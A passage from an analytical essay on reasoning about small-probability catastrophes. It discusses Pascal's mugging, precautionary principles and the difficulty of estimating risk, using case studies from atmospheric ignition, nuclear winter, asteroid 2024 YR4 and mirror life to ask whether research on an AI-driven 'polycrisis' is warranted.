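Risk aversion is also a weaker reason to abandon expected value than it may seem. A 2 in 100 million chance of killing 6 billion people amounts to 120 expected deaths. Kent argues that risk-averse people should consider this at least as bad as 120 certain deaths, and perhaps much worse. Someone who finds expected value too reckless should therefore spend more on preventing unlikely catastrophes. Risk aversion would give Bostrom's Pascal a reason to keep his wallet, because he is gambling it on a prize, but it would give his descendant more reason to buy the pint.

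The Effective Altruism Forum's reference page *Pascal's mugging* compares work on existential risk to voting. One vote hardly ever decides an election, but many people think voting is worthwhile because the result affects millions. The comparison works because voters do decide elections together. If 1,000 researchers each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, the group has a chance of about 1%. But there is no reason to think that 1,000 people who gave their wallets to muggers would achieve anything. So a small probability deserves more weight when it is one person's share of a larger one.

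Anyone who follows expected value without limit still has to pay the mugger, which most people find absurd. One solution is to cap the loss assigned to any outcome. If no loss can exceed a million units, the research threshold in the earlier example can't fall below about 1 in a million. But once a loss is near the cap, the deaths of billions more people would add almost nothing to it, and the cap is as arbitrary as a de minimis threshold.

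*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his expected value estimates. This is good advice, since nobody can tell a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion from one a thousand times smaller. But it doesn't settle the matter, because the true probability could also be a thousand times larger.

Another reply is that far-fetched possibilities cancel out. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider the worry that dropping a pencil might somehow destroy the world. No plausible mechanism connects the two, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it. Balfour's mugger answers that the two risks are almost certainly not exactly equal, and that with so much at stake even the smallest difference should decide what we do. That is true, but the difference can't guide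 us if we have no idea which risk is larger. The argument that the possibilities cancel out is weaker when there is a known mechanism. For example, we have some idea how several AI harms at once could overwhelm a hospital system, but no comparable account of how they would strengthen it.

### Precaution that needs more than a possibility

Bales argues that each of his claims is plausible enough to explore "from a precautionary perspective", but he doesn't say which version of precaution he means. There are many, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes two well-known ones. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A statement from a 1998 conference at Wingspread goes further and puts the burden of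 proof on the people who want to carry out a risky activity.

If any possible harm were enough to trigger them, precautionary principles would forbid almost everything. *The Paralyzing Principle*, from the Cato Institute, accepts that it can make sense to spend money to guard against a small chance of disaster, but objects that every option carries risks. A ban on advanced AI might prevent a polycrisis, but it might also prevent the discovery of a vaccine that would have stopped a deadly pandemic. Several philosophers have therefore proposed principles that apply only to some possible harms.

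#### Gardiner's realistic outcomes

Stephen Gardiner starts from a rule called maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. He thinks it is reasonable only under four conditions, which he adapts from John Rawls:

- Nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably.
- People care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
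- The outcomes under consideration are in some sense "realistic".

The AI polycrisis meets the first and third conditions. The second is doubtful, because many people care a great deal about the medicines and higher incomes that AI might bring. The separate harms and some of their interactions probably meet the fourth, but a permanent dictatorship may not.

Maximin is also a poor argument for research. The costs in this table come from the earlier decision model, and prevention is assumed to reliably halve the loss.

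| Option | Loss if the danger is real and a study would detect it | Loss if the danger is real and a study would miss it | Loss if there is no danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Study, then prevent if warned | 510.1 | 1,000.1 | 0.1 |
| Prevent now | 510 | 510 | 10 |

Maximin ranks the study last of the three options because, at worst, people pay for it and the catastrophe happens anyway. It favours immediate prevention, which Bales says he hasn't justified. But if prevention might fail completely, its worst outcome is a loss of 1,010, and maximin favours doing nothing. Gardiner wouldn't apply maximin in that case, since no option guarantees an acceptable result. His principle would be more useful if researchers found a safeguard that reliably ruled out catastrophe at a tolerable cost.

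#### Shue's understood mechanism

Henry Shue (2015) developed his version for climate change. *Uncertainty as the Reason for Action* argues that we should act promptly, even without a precise probability, if the possible loss is massive, prevention isn't excessively expensive, and the danger passes a minimum level of likelihood. A danger passes this last test, which Shue calls the "anti-paranoia requirement", if scientists understand well how the loss would happen and can see the necessary conditions building up. Shue adds that an unknown probability isn't necessarily a small one.

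The polycrisis passes only part of Shue's test. We understand fairly well how blackouts spread and how emergencies exhaust hospitals, and one condition for such harms is clearly building up, because companies are using AI for more and more tasks. We understand much less about how the damage would become permanent. But Shue offers his conditions as sufficient for action, not necessary, so a threat that fails some of them may still warrant action. The gap also suggests what to study, since research could show whether a mechanism for permanent damage exists.

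Waiting for a well-understood mechanism can be dangerous too. In 1978 the glaciologist J. H. Mercer warned that burning fossil fuels could melt the ice of West Antarctica. In 2007 the UN's climate panel still considered a collapse unlikely in the twenty-first century. Research published in 2014 found that the collapse had already become irreversible, although it would probably take another two or three centuries. Shue concludes that the last chance to prevent a disaster may come long before the disaster begins. The same could be true of AI if a government or company gained lasting control years before most people felt any harm. That possibility is a reason to do the research early.

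#### Steel's proportionality

Daniel Steel's precautionary principle has three adjustable parts: how serious the harm is, how much we know about it, and which precaution to take. Uncertainty must not be a reason for failing to act against a serious threat. The precaution must also be proportionate, which for Steel means consistent and efficient. It is consistent if the standard of evidence used to justify it doesn't also count against it, and efficient if it is the cheapest of the consistent options.

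Bare possibility is not a consistent reason to ban AI. If a story with no evidence behind it can justify a ban, an equally unsupported story about a war over enforcing the ban can rule it out. This objection is much weaker against research on the polycrisis, because research costs little and few studies could plausibly cause a catastrophe, apart from those that might teach someone how to build a weapon.

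Steel's principle seems to fit Bales's argument best of the three, because it lets modest evidence justify a modest precaution. But Steel also insists that uncertainty must not lead to endless delay, so a government that answered every warning about AI by commissioning another study would violate his principle. Anyone who calls for more research on these grounds should also say which findings, or what date, would lead to a decision.

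### One deployment at a time

Even a well-designed precautionary principle can fail if people apply it to one decision at a time. The philosopher Johanna Thoma raised this problem in general, and Vredenburgh applies it to AI. Suppose a risk of 0.1% is enough to require precaution, and each new use of AI in a bank, hospital or army adds a risk of 1 in a million. No single use comes near the threshold, but 10,000 of them add up to a risk of about 1%.

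A hospital that considers only its own system sees a tiny risk and a large benefit, so Vredenburgh thinks a precautionary principle would probably require it to go ahead. But a government that considers all 10,000 systems together should be cautious. The principle doesn't determine whether it is right to consider the systems separately or together. Waiting until the total gets close to the threshold doesn't help, because the threshold is vague and one more system never seems to make the difference.

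The problem is worse if the systems interact. Ten systems can form 45 pairs, while 100 can form 4,950. If part of the danger comes from pairs of systems that fail together, the hundredth system adds much more risk than the tenth, even if the two are identical. An assessor who tests each system separately will miss this.

One response is to set a limit on the total risk and make each new system use up part of it, as some countries do with carbon emissions. Another is to charge the owner of each system for the expected harm it adds, which doesn't require a threshold. Both require an estimate of how much risk a system adds, which nobody can make well yet. Vredenburgh is pessimistic for a different reason. She expects political and cultural habits to decide how far ahead governments look, and governments' record on climate change suggests they won't look far enough.

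### When the calculation itself may be wrong

So far, the small probabilities have been ones that we could take at face value. Ord and colleagues argue that we often can't. If a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion, that is only the risk if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. The rule that applied to Bales's assumptions also applies here:

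P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall risk is:

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

This risk is about 1 in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

It isn't pessimistic to assume a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. Balfour's dialogue also contains an arithmetic error, since the mugger says that a tenth of a life of 20,000 days is 200 days, when it is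 2,000.

"Probing the Improbable" distinguishes errors in calculation from errors in the model or the underlying theory. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars probe because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. They predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactivity helps to keep it warm.

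Doubt about an argument could lower the estimated risk as well as raise it, but when the estimate is 1 in a billion, almost any other figure would be higher. Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument might be flawed. Even if there is a 90% chance that we should take the report at face value, the remaining 10% raises the risk to about 1 in 10 million, 100 times the original figure.

#### The particle colliders

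Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States, some people feared that it could create strangelets, hypothetical particles that might convert the whole Earth into a different kind of matter. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time without destroying stars or the Moon. One group used the rate at which stars explode to calculate that the risk over the collider's ten-year life was less than 2 in 100 million.

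Kent thought this was far from reassuring, since the figure amounts to 120 expected deaths. Nobody would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The group had also claimed that its result made the collider safe to run for 500 million years, but the calculation allowed a high probability of destroying the Earth in that time. A second group had said that a possible risk of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it.

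Kent says these figures are upper limits, not estimates. If current physics is right, the true risk is zero. The physicists also had theoretical reasons to think strangelets couldn't form, which he doesn't assess.

Ord and colleagues add that the first group's calculation had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%. The overall risk would then stay below 2 in 100 million only if the chance of disaster, given an error, was less than about 1 in 150,000. The calculation was in fact flawed, because the Earth's survival is poor evidence that such collisions are safe when nobody would be here to notice if they had destroyed it. Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected limit was below 1 in a trillion per year, so the danger turned out to be even smaller.

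Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The collider's defenders had a better kind of argument, with three layers. Several theories imply that such a black hole would evaporate at once. If it didn't, it would probably keep its electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced similar black holes without destroying the Earth. If that was wrong too, black holes that could destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues still wanted more analysis. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it would be bold to assume this without a further argument. The collider has since run without disaster,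 which we would also expect if the risk had been 1 in a million.

Nordmann seems right that the black hole is implausible. He also says that the idea hasn't proven worthy of sustained discussion, but physicists did discuss it at length, and their findings are the best reason to think it implausible. Ord and colleagues have the opposite weakness, because their formula applies to any disaster that somebody can describe. Its result depends heavily on the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, which they admit is mostly a guess. Even if a safety report contains a mistake, the Earth is in danger only if several well-supported parts of physics are wrong in just the right way.

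#### Confident dismissals of the polycrisis

The formula matters most to people who think the risk of a polycrisis catastrophe is tiny. Suppose a critic multiplies the probabilities of several steps and gets a risk of 1 in 10 million. Arguments about the future of society are much less reliable than arguments in physics, so we might give this one a 5% chance of being flawed. If the risk given a flaw is 0.1%, the overall risk is about 1 in 20,000, or 500 times the critic's figure. That is 0.005%, which is below the 0.1% research threshold in the earlier example. Doubting the critic's calculation therefore doesn't automatically make the danger worth studying, but it would if the loss were 100 times larger.

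The formula makes little difference to someone who starts with a higher estimate. If the estimate is 0.8%, there is a 20% chance that it is flawed, and the risk if it is flawed is 0.1%, the result is 0.66%.

A critic who wants to show that the risk is negligible would do better to give several separate reasons, as the black-hole argument does, than to make one calculation more precise. For example, voters might remove a government that abused AI, rival states might restrain it, and its own officials might refuse to obey. But these safeguards would have to be fairly independent, and in a polycrisis, disinformation and surveillance could weaken the voters, the officials and the alliances between rival states at once.

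## What happened when other plausible catastrophes were studied

Scientists have investigated several possible catastrophes before anyone knew how likely they were. Physicists ruled one out with a calculation, and astronomers regularly rule out asteroid impacts by observing the asteroid for longer. Scientists still disagree about nuclear winter after more than forty years of research, and biologists who studied mirror life became more worried about it. These cases help show which plausible dangers research can settle, but not how likely a polycrisis catastrophe is.

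### Setting fire to the atmosphere

During the Second World War, some physicists worried that an atomic bomb might be hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released would heat the surrounding air, so the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. There was concern in Germany too. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a recollection that Hitler disliked the idea of ruling a planet that might turn into "a glowing star".

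At Los Alamos, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller reduced the problem to comparing two rates. Fusion adds energy to the hot air, and the air loses energy as its electrons give off radiation, most of which escapes. If the air loses energy faster than it gains it at every temperature, the reaction dies out.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. They gave each nucleus a target area of 2 barns (the barn is a tiny unit of area used in nuclear physics). Experimenters who fired neutrons and alpha particles at nitrogen had measured a target area of at most about an eighth of a barn.

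Even on these assumptions, the losses were always larger than the gains. Above about 100 billion degrees, though, they were only about 1.6 times as large. But a bomb would have to heat a ball of air more than 50 metres in radius to that temperature, which would take the complete fission of over 1,000 tonnes of material. The bombs of 1945 contained less than a tenth of a tonne.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. They also wrote that their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, so more work was highly desirable. The Institute of Physics of the Polish Academy of Sciences dates their report to 1946, the year after the first bomb test. The report is more cautious than Hans Bethe, who said in a 1991 interview cited by Inside Science that physicists already knew before the test that ignition was impossible.

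This is about as well as a study of a plausible catastrophe can go. The physicists could set an upper limit on the danger and show that even that limit was safe, so they didn't need a probability. Their argument could still have been wrong, but only if it contained a mistake large enough to outweigh some very pessimistic assumptions.

### Nuclear winter

In 1983 Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Carl Sagan and two colleagues published *Nuclear winter*, which used models of volcanic eruptions to estimate how a nuclear war would affect the climate. In many of their simulated wars, with explosions totalling several thousand megatons, smoke and dust encircled the Earth within one to two weeks. Average light levels could fall to a few per cent of normal, and land temperatures to between −15 and −25 °C. The five scientists described their results as necessarily imprecise.

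In 1990 the same five scientists, Turco, Toon and colleagues, reviewed the research that had followed in *Climate and Smoke*. They reported that scientists had adjusted many of the theory's numbers, but that the adjustments had largely cancelled out. They also described a further danger, severe damage to the ozone layer in the Northern Hemisphere. The review is useful evidence that the theory had survived some scrutiny, although the reviewers were not neutral, since the theory was their own.

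The US Congress later asked for a new assessment, which the National Academies published in June 2025. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) traces a chain from the choice of targets through fires, smoke and climate to harvests and societies, and finds that scientists understand the climate fairly well and the other links much less well. For example, the effect of the smoke depends on how high it rises. Rain and other processes remove smoke from the lower atmosphere fairly quickly, but smoke that reaches the stratosphere can stay there for years. To predict the height, researchers need to know how a bombed city would burn, and they have poor data on the flammable material in modern cities.

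The danger has also changed because nuclear arsenals have shrunk. Some earlier studies assumed that countries would explode tens of thousands of powerful warheads, more than they could today. The committee proposed four scenarios for future research, with 1, 150, 400 and 2,000 warheads, assuming that countries would use about half of their stockpiles. Nuclear winter could therefore be less severe than scientists feared in 1983, even if the original physics was right.

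The National Academies committee didn't calculate the effects of any of its four scenarios. It recommended that research groups run different models on the same inputs and compare the results, as climate scientists already do. It called the length of its list of recommendations "daunting" and didn't rank them. That is understandable for a subject that spans so many disciplines, but a funder still has to decide which study to pay for first, which is the problem Peirce tried to solve.

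Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that the message at the study's launch was to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes. This makes sense for most planning, but it is worse advice for studying existential risk, since the extreme cases are the most likely to be existential. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes scientists as still divided.

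### The asteroid that might have hit in 2032

On 27 December 2024, astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered an asteroid, 2024 YR4, and soon calculated a roughly 0.05% chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. It was about 60 metres across, large enough to devastate a city but not to threaten humanity. The meteor that exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia in 2013 was about 20 metres across and injured more than 1,500 people.

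*Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) reconstructs what happened next from interviews with 36 specialists and about 900 emails. The estimated chance of impact passed 1% in late January and peaked at 3.1% on 18 February. Five days later it was 0.004%, or 1 in 26,000, according to the International Asteroid Warning Network's *Final Notification* (2025).

The estimated probability that an asteroid will hit the Earth can rise and then drop to zero without the asteroid changing course. Suppose astronomers know only that it will cross a line a million kilometres long, with every point equally likely. The Earth, about 12,700 kilometres wide, covers about 1.3% of the line, so the probability of a hit is about 1.3%. Better observations then shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres. If the Earth is still on it, the probability rises to about 3.2%. If the next observations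 shorten the line again and the Earth is no longer on it, the probability drops to zero.

Astronomers understood this at the time. In January, while the estimate was still below 1%, one of them warned NASA that it might reach 4% or 5% before, hopefully, falling to zero. So a rising estimate can be a normal stage in ruling out a danger. The fall to nearly zero doesn't show that 3.1% was a mistake, because about 97 out of 100 asteroids with that probability should miss.

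The asteroid also had about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon until NASA (2026) ruled out an impact with observations from the James Webb Space Telescope. NASA attributed the change to a more precise measurement of the orbit, not a shift in the orbit itself.

#### The official thresholds

Governments have agreed in advance on the probabilities that should trigger a response to an asteroid:

| Response | Probability of impact | Size | Time limit |
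|---|---|---|---|
| The International Asteroid Warning Network issues a warning | Above 1% | Over about 10 metres | None stated |
| Space agencies start planning a mission to investigate or deflect the asteroid | Above 1% | Over about 50 metres | Impact within 50 years |

The network issued its first real warning, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), when the probability of impact was 1.3%. The asteroid also met the guideline for planning a mission, but the agencies decided to wait until about the end of April, when the asteroid would become too faint for most telescopes. They reasoned that they would lose little time and might learn that no mission was needed.

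Research began long before either threshold was reached. Other telescopes routinely follow up new asteroids, and several observed this one within hours of its discovery, before anyone knew that it might be dangerous. Asteroid defence therefore works much like the decision model with separate thresholds for research and action. A space mission needs a threshold, but observing is so cheap that it hardly needs one.

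The 1% rule is cruder than that model in that it sets a minimum asteroid size but uses the same probability threshold for every asteroid above it. A 0.5% chance of an impact that could end civilisation would be far worse than a 2% chance of losing a city, so it would be a mistake to use the 1% threshold for existential risks.

Waiting also had a drawback, because the best time to study a danger can pass before anyone has a strong reason to study it. Radar can measure an asteroid's orbit very precisely, but only while the asteroid is close. By the time astronomers raised the danger rating of 2024 YR4, it was moving out of range of the only suitable radar still working. A specialist told Borzych that the larger Arecibo radar, which was badly damaged in 2020, would probably have settled the question early on.

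### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, which are mirror images of each other. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Evolution couldn't produce one, because it would have to flip every molecule at once, but scientists might eventually build one.

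In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024) that nobody should create mirror bacteria. They reported that most of them had initially doubted that the bacteria could pose a major risk, but that after a detailed analysis they had become "deeply concerned about the plausibility of widespread harm". Some had long hoped to create mirror bacteria, so they had reasons to reach the opposite conclusion.

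Immune systems and the viruses that normally kill bacteria both recognise microbes partly by their shape, so mirror bacteria might escape both. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted the cutting that precedes some immune responses and didn't reliably trigger antibodies. Mirror bacteria might also find enough food. Much natural food has the wrong handedness for them, but some nutrients have no handedness, and common bacteria such as *E. coli* can live on those alone. The scientists couldn't rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

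They gave no probability and said only that the ability to create mirror life was probably at least a decade away. Yet they went further than Bales does and recommended prevention as well as research. Prevention is easier to justify for mirror life than for AI, because it would require giving up so little. Chemists can make useful mirror molecules without mirror bacteria, and the proposed ban would not affect most of that work. A government that tried to prevent an AI polycrisis might have to restrict technology that millions of people already use.

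By late 2026 the warning had influenced many people, but the evidence had changed less. The WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) accepts that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm, and notes that nobody has reported a mirror organism that reproduces. It relies heavily on the 2024 analysis, so it shows acceptance of the warning but doesn't independently confirm it. According to BBC Science Focus, the UN's scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life was growing. Laboratories have already made mirror enzymes that can copy mirror genetic material.

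The people who warned about mirror bacteria don't think anyone is trying to create them now, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, and several American funders have said they won't pay for such work. The main dispute is about earlier steps. In 2025 *Nature* published a commentary by T. Zhu, listed in *Mirror Life* (2025), on whether research on mirror-image molecular biology should stop. Some scientists would stop short of building a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the part of a cell that makes proteins. Others are working on protection, and *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reports a possible way to detect mirror organisms.

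The most direct test would be to build a mirror bacterium and see what it did, which is what the scientists want to prevent. If the ban works, nobody will find out whether the worst fears were justified, though researchers can still test parts of the argument, for example by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules.

### Extreme climate change

The dispute that most resembles the one over Bales's argument is about climate change. In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues argued that the possibility that warming could lead to worldwide societal collapse or even human extinction was "dangerously underexplored". They proposed a research programme without claiming that such outcomes were likely. Part of the programme concerned cascades in which climate damage sets off other crises, which is close to what Bales calls INTERACTION.

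Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (2022). They mainly objected that climate research already relied heavily on scenarios with implausibly high emissions. Kemp and colleagues answered that catastrophic risks were neglected, plausible and safe to study.

Both sides could be right, because they were partly talking about different steps. Researchers may have paid too much attention to futures in which countries burn enormous amounts of coal, and too little to what four degrees of warming would do to trade, migration and war. Strong warming could also follow from moderate emissions if the climate is more sensitive than expected. The same distinction is useful for AI. A critic who finds Bales's assumptions about the spread of AI too extreme has a reason to change the scenario, but not necessarily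 to stop studying how harms interact.

The critics were right that attention to a scenario can make it seem more likely than it is. If hundreds of papers use the same extreme scenario because it makes their results easy to compare, readers may start to treat it as a forecast. They could make the same mistake with a popular story about an AI polycrisis.

### Why the polycrisis is harder to study

Research went furthest where scientists had an object to observe or could calculate a limit on the danger.

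| Danger | What scientists can calculate or observe | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric ignition | A limit on the energy gained, compared with the energy lost | All but ruled out |
| Asteroid 2024 YR4 | The asteroid's position | Ruled out for the next century |
| Nuclear winter | How the climate responds to smoke, but not which war will happen and only roughly how cities burn | Still disputed |
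| Mirror life | How living things respond to mirror molecules, but not to a mirror organism | Concern has grown, but there is no agreed probability |
| Extreme climate change | How the climate responds to emissions, but much less about how societies respond | Still disputed |
| AI polycrisis | Some of the separate harms, but few of their interactions | No well-founded estimate |

The method that worked for atmospheric ignition fails for the polycrisis. If we make the most pessimistic assumption at every uncertain step, we always get a catastrophe, because feedback between harms can then grow almost without limit. The physicists could calculate how much energy the reaction would lose to radiation, but society has no equivalent to those losses. There is also no closed model, meaning one that includes everything that could significantly affect the result. A model that combined unemployment,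 disinformation and cyberattacks would still leave out elections, wars and new inventions.

Astronomers can also test their methods repeatedly, because two or three asteroids a year briefly receive the lowest danger rating above zero. When the estimated chance of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth was at its peak, three centres that calculated it separately got 3.1%, 2.8% and 2.3%. Estimates of existential risk from AI differ by a factor of hundreds, and there is no series of similar cases that could bring them closer. An official 1% threshold for AI catastrophe would therefore mean little, because people would disagree about whether the world had reached it. Governments could still agree in advance to respond to something they can observe, such as a hospital system that can no longer run without its AI tools.

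Research on nuclear winter is probably the best guide to what polycrisis research would be like. The National Academies committee found that uncertainty accumulates along the chain of events and is greatest in the parts that depend heavily on human behaviour. Paradoxically, it noted, these are also the parts where policy is most needed. Human behaviour affects almost every link in Bales's chain, compared with only some in the nuclear one. After several decades of work, researchers might understand how disinformation slows the response to a cyberattack and still disagree about whether humanity could lose its future through such a chain of events.

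The research could still be useful. The nuclear winter studies found that the height of the smoke was crucial, and polycrisis studies might find something equally important, such as how long a government takes to recover between emergencies. But a funder who expects an answer like the one for 2024 YR4 will be disappointed. The research is easier to defend if it could change a decision even without settling the overall probability.

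### Why these cases give no base rate

None of these dangers has ended civilisation, but for several reasons this does not show that feared catastrophes usually do not happen.

We could get almost any success rate for early warnings by choosing which cases to count. People remember the cases in this section because they were dramatic and left good records. Scientists have surely raised many other possible catastrophes, dismissed them quickly and written nothing down, and adding those would make warnings look less reliable. A list of asbestos, leaded petrol and CFC damage to the ozone layer would make warnings look very reliable. None of those three was an existential danger, but neither was 2024 YR4, which this section includes.

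A warning can also prevent the disaster that would have proved it right. If nobody ever builds a mirror bacterium, a historian in 2100 might call the 2024 warning a false alarm. Similarly, no large nuclear war has taken place to test the theory of nuclear winter. And no list of past dangers could include one that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to compile it. The same gap weakened the first safety argument for particle colliders.

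Even four dangers picked at random would be too small a sample to tell us much about the risk. If each had a 0.8% chance of ending in catastrophe, there would be about a 97% chance of seeing no catastrophe. If each had a 10% chance, we would still see none about 66% of the time. Seeing no catastrophe in four cases therefore does little to distinguish a risk that many people would tolerate from one that almost nobody would.

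A better sample would include every warning published in a particular period, selected before anyone checked how the warnings turned out. Researchers could then count how many dangers were judged smaller or larger after study, how many stayed disputed, and how much the investigations cost. They could use these results to estimate how often research on plausible dangers is worth the effort. They still couldn't calculate a rate for existential catastrophes, and they would learn little about the polycrisis unless enough of the warnings concerned societies and not just physics or biology.
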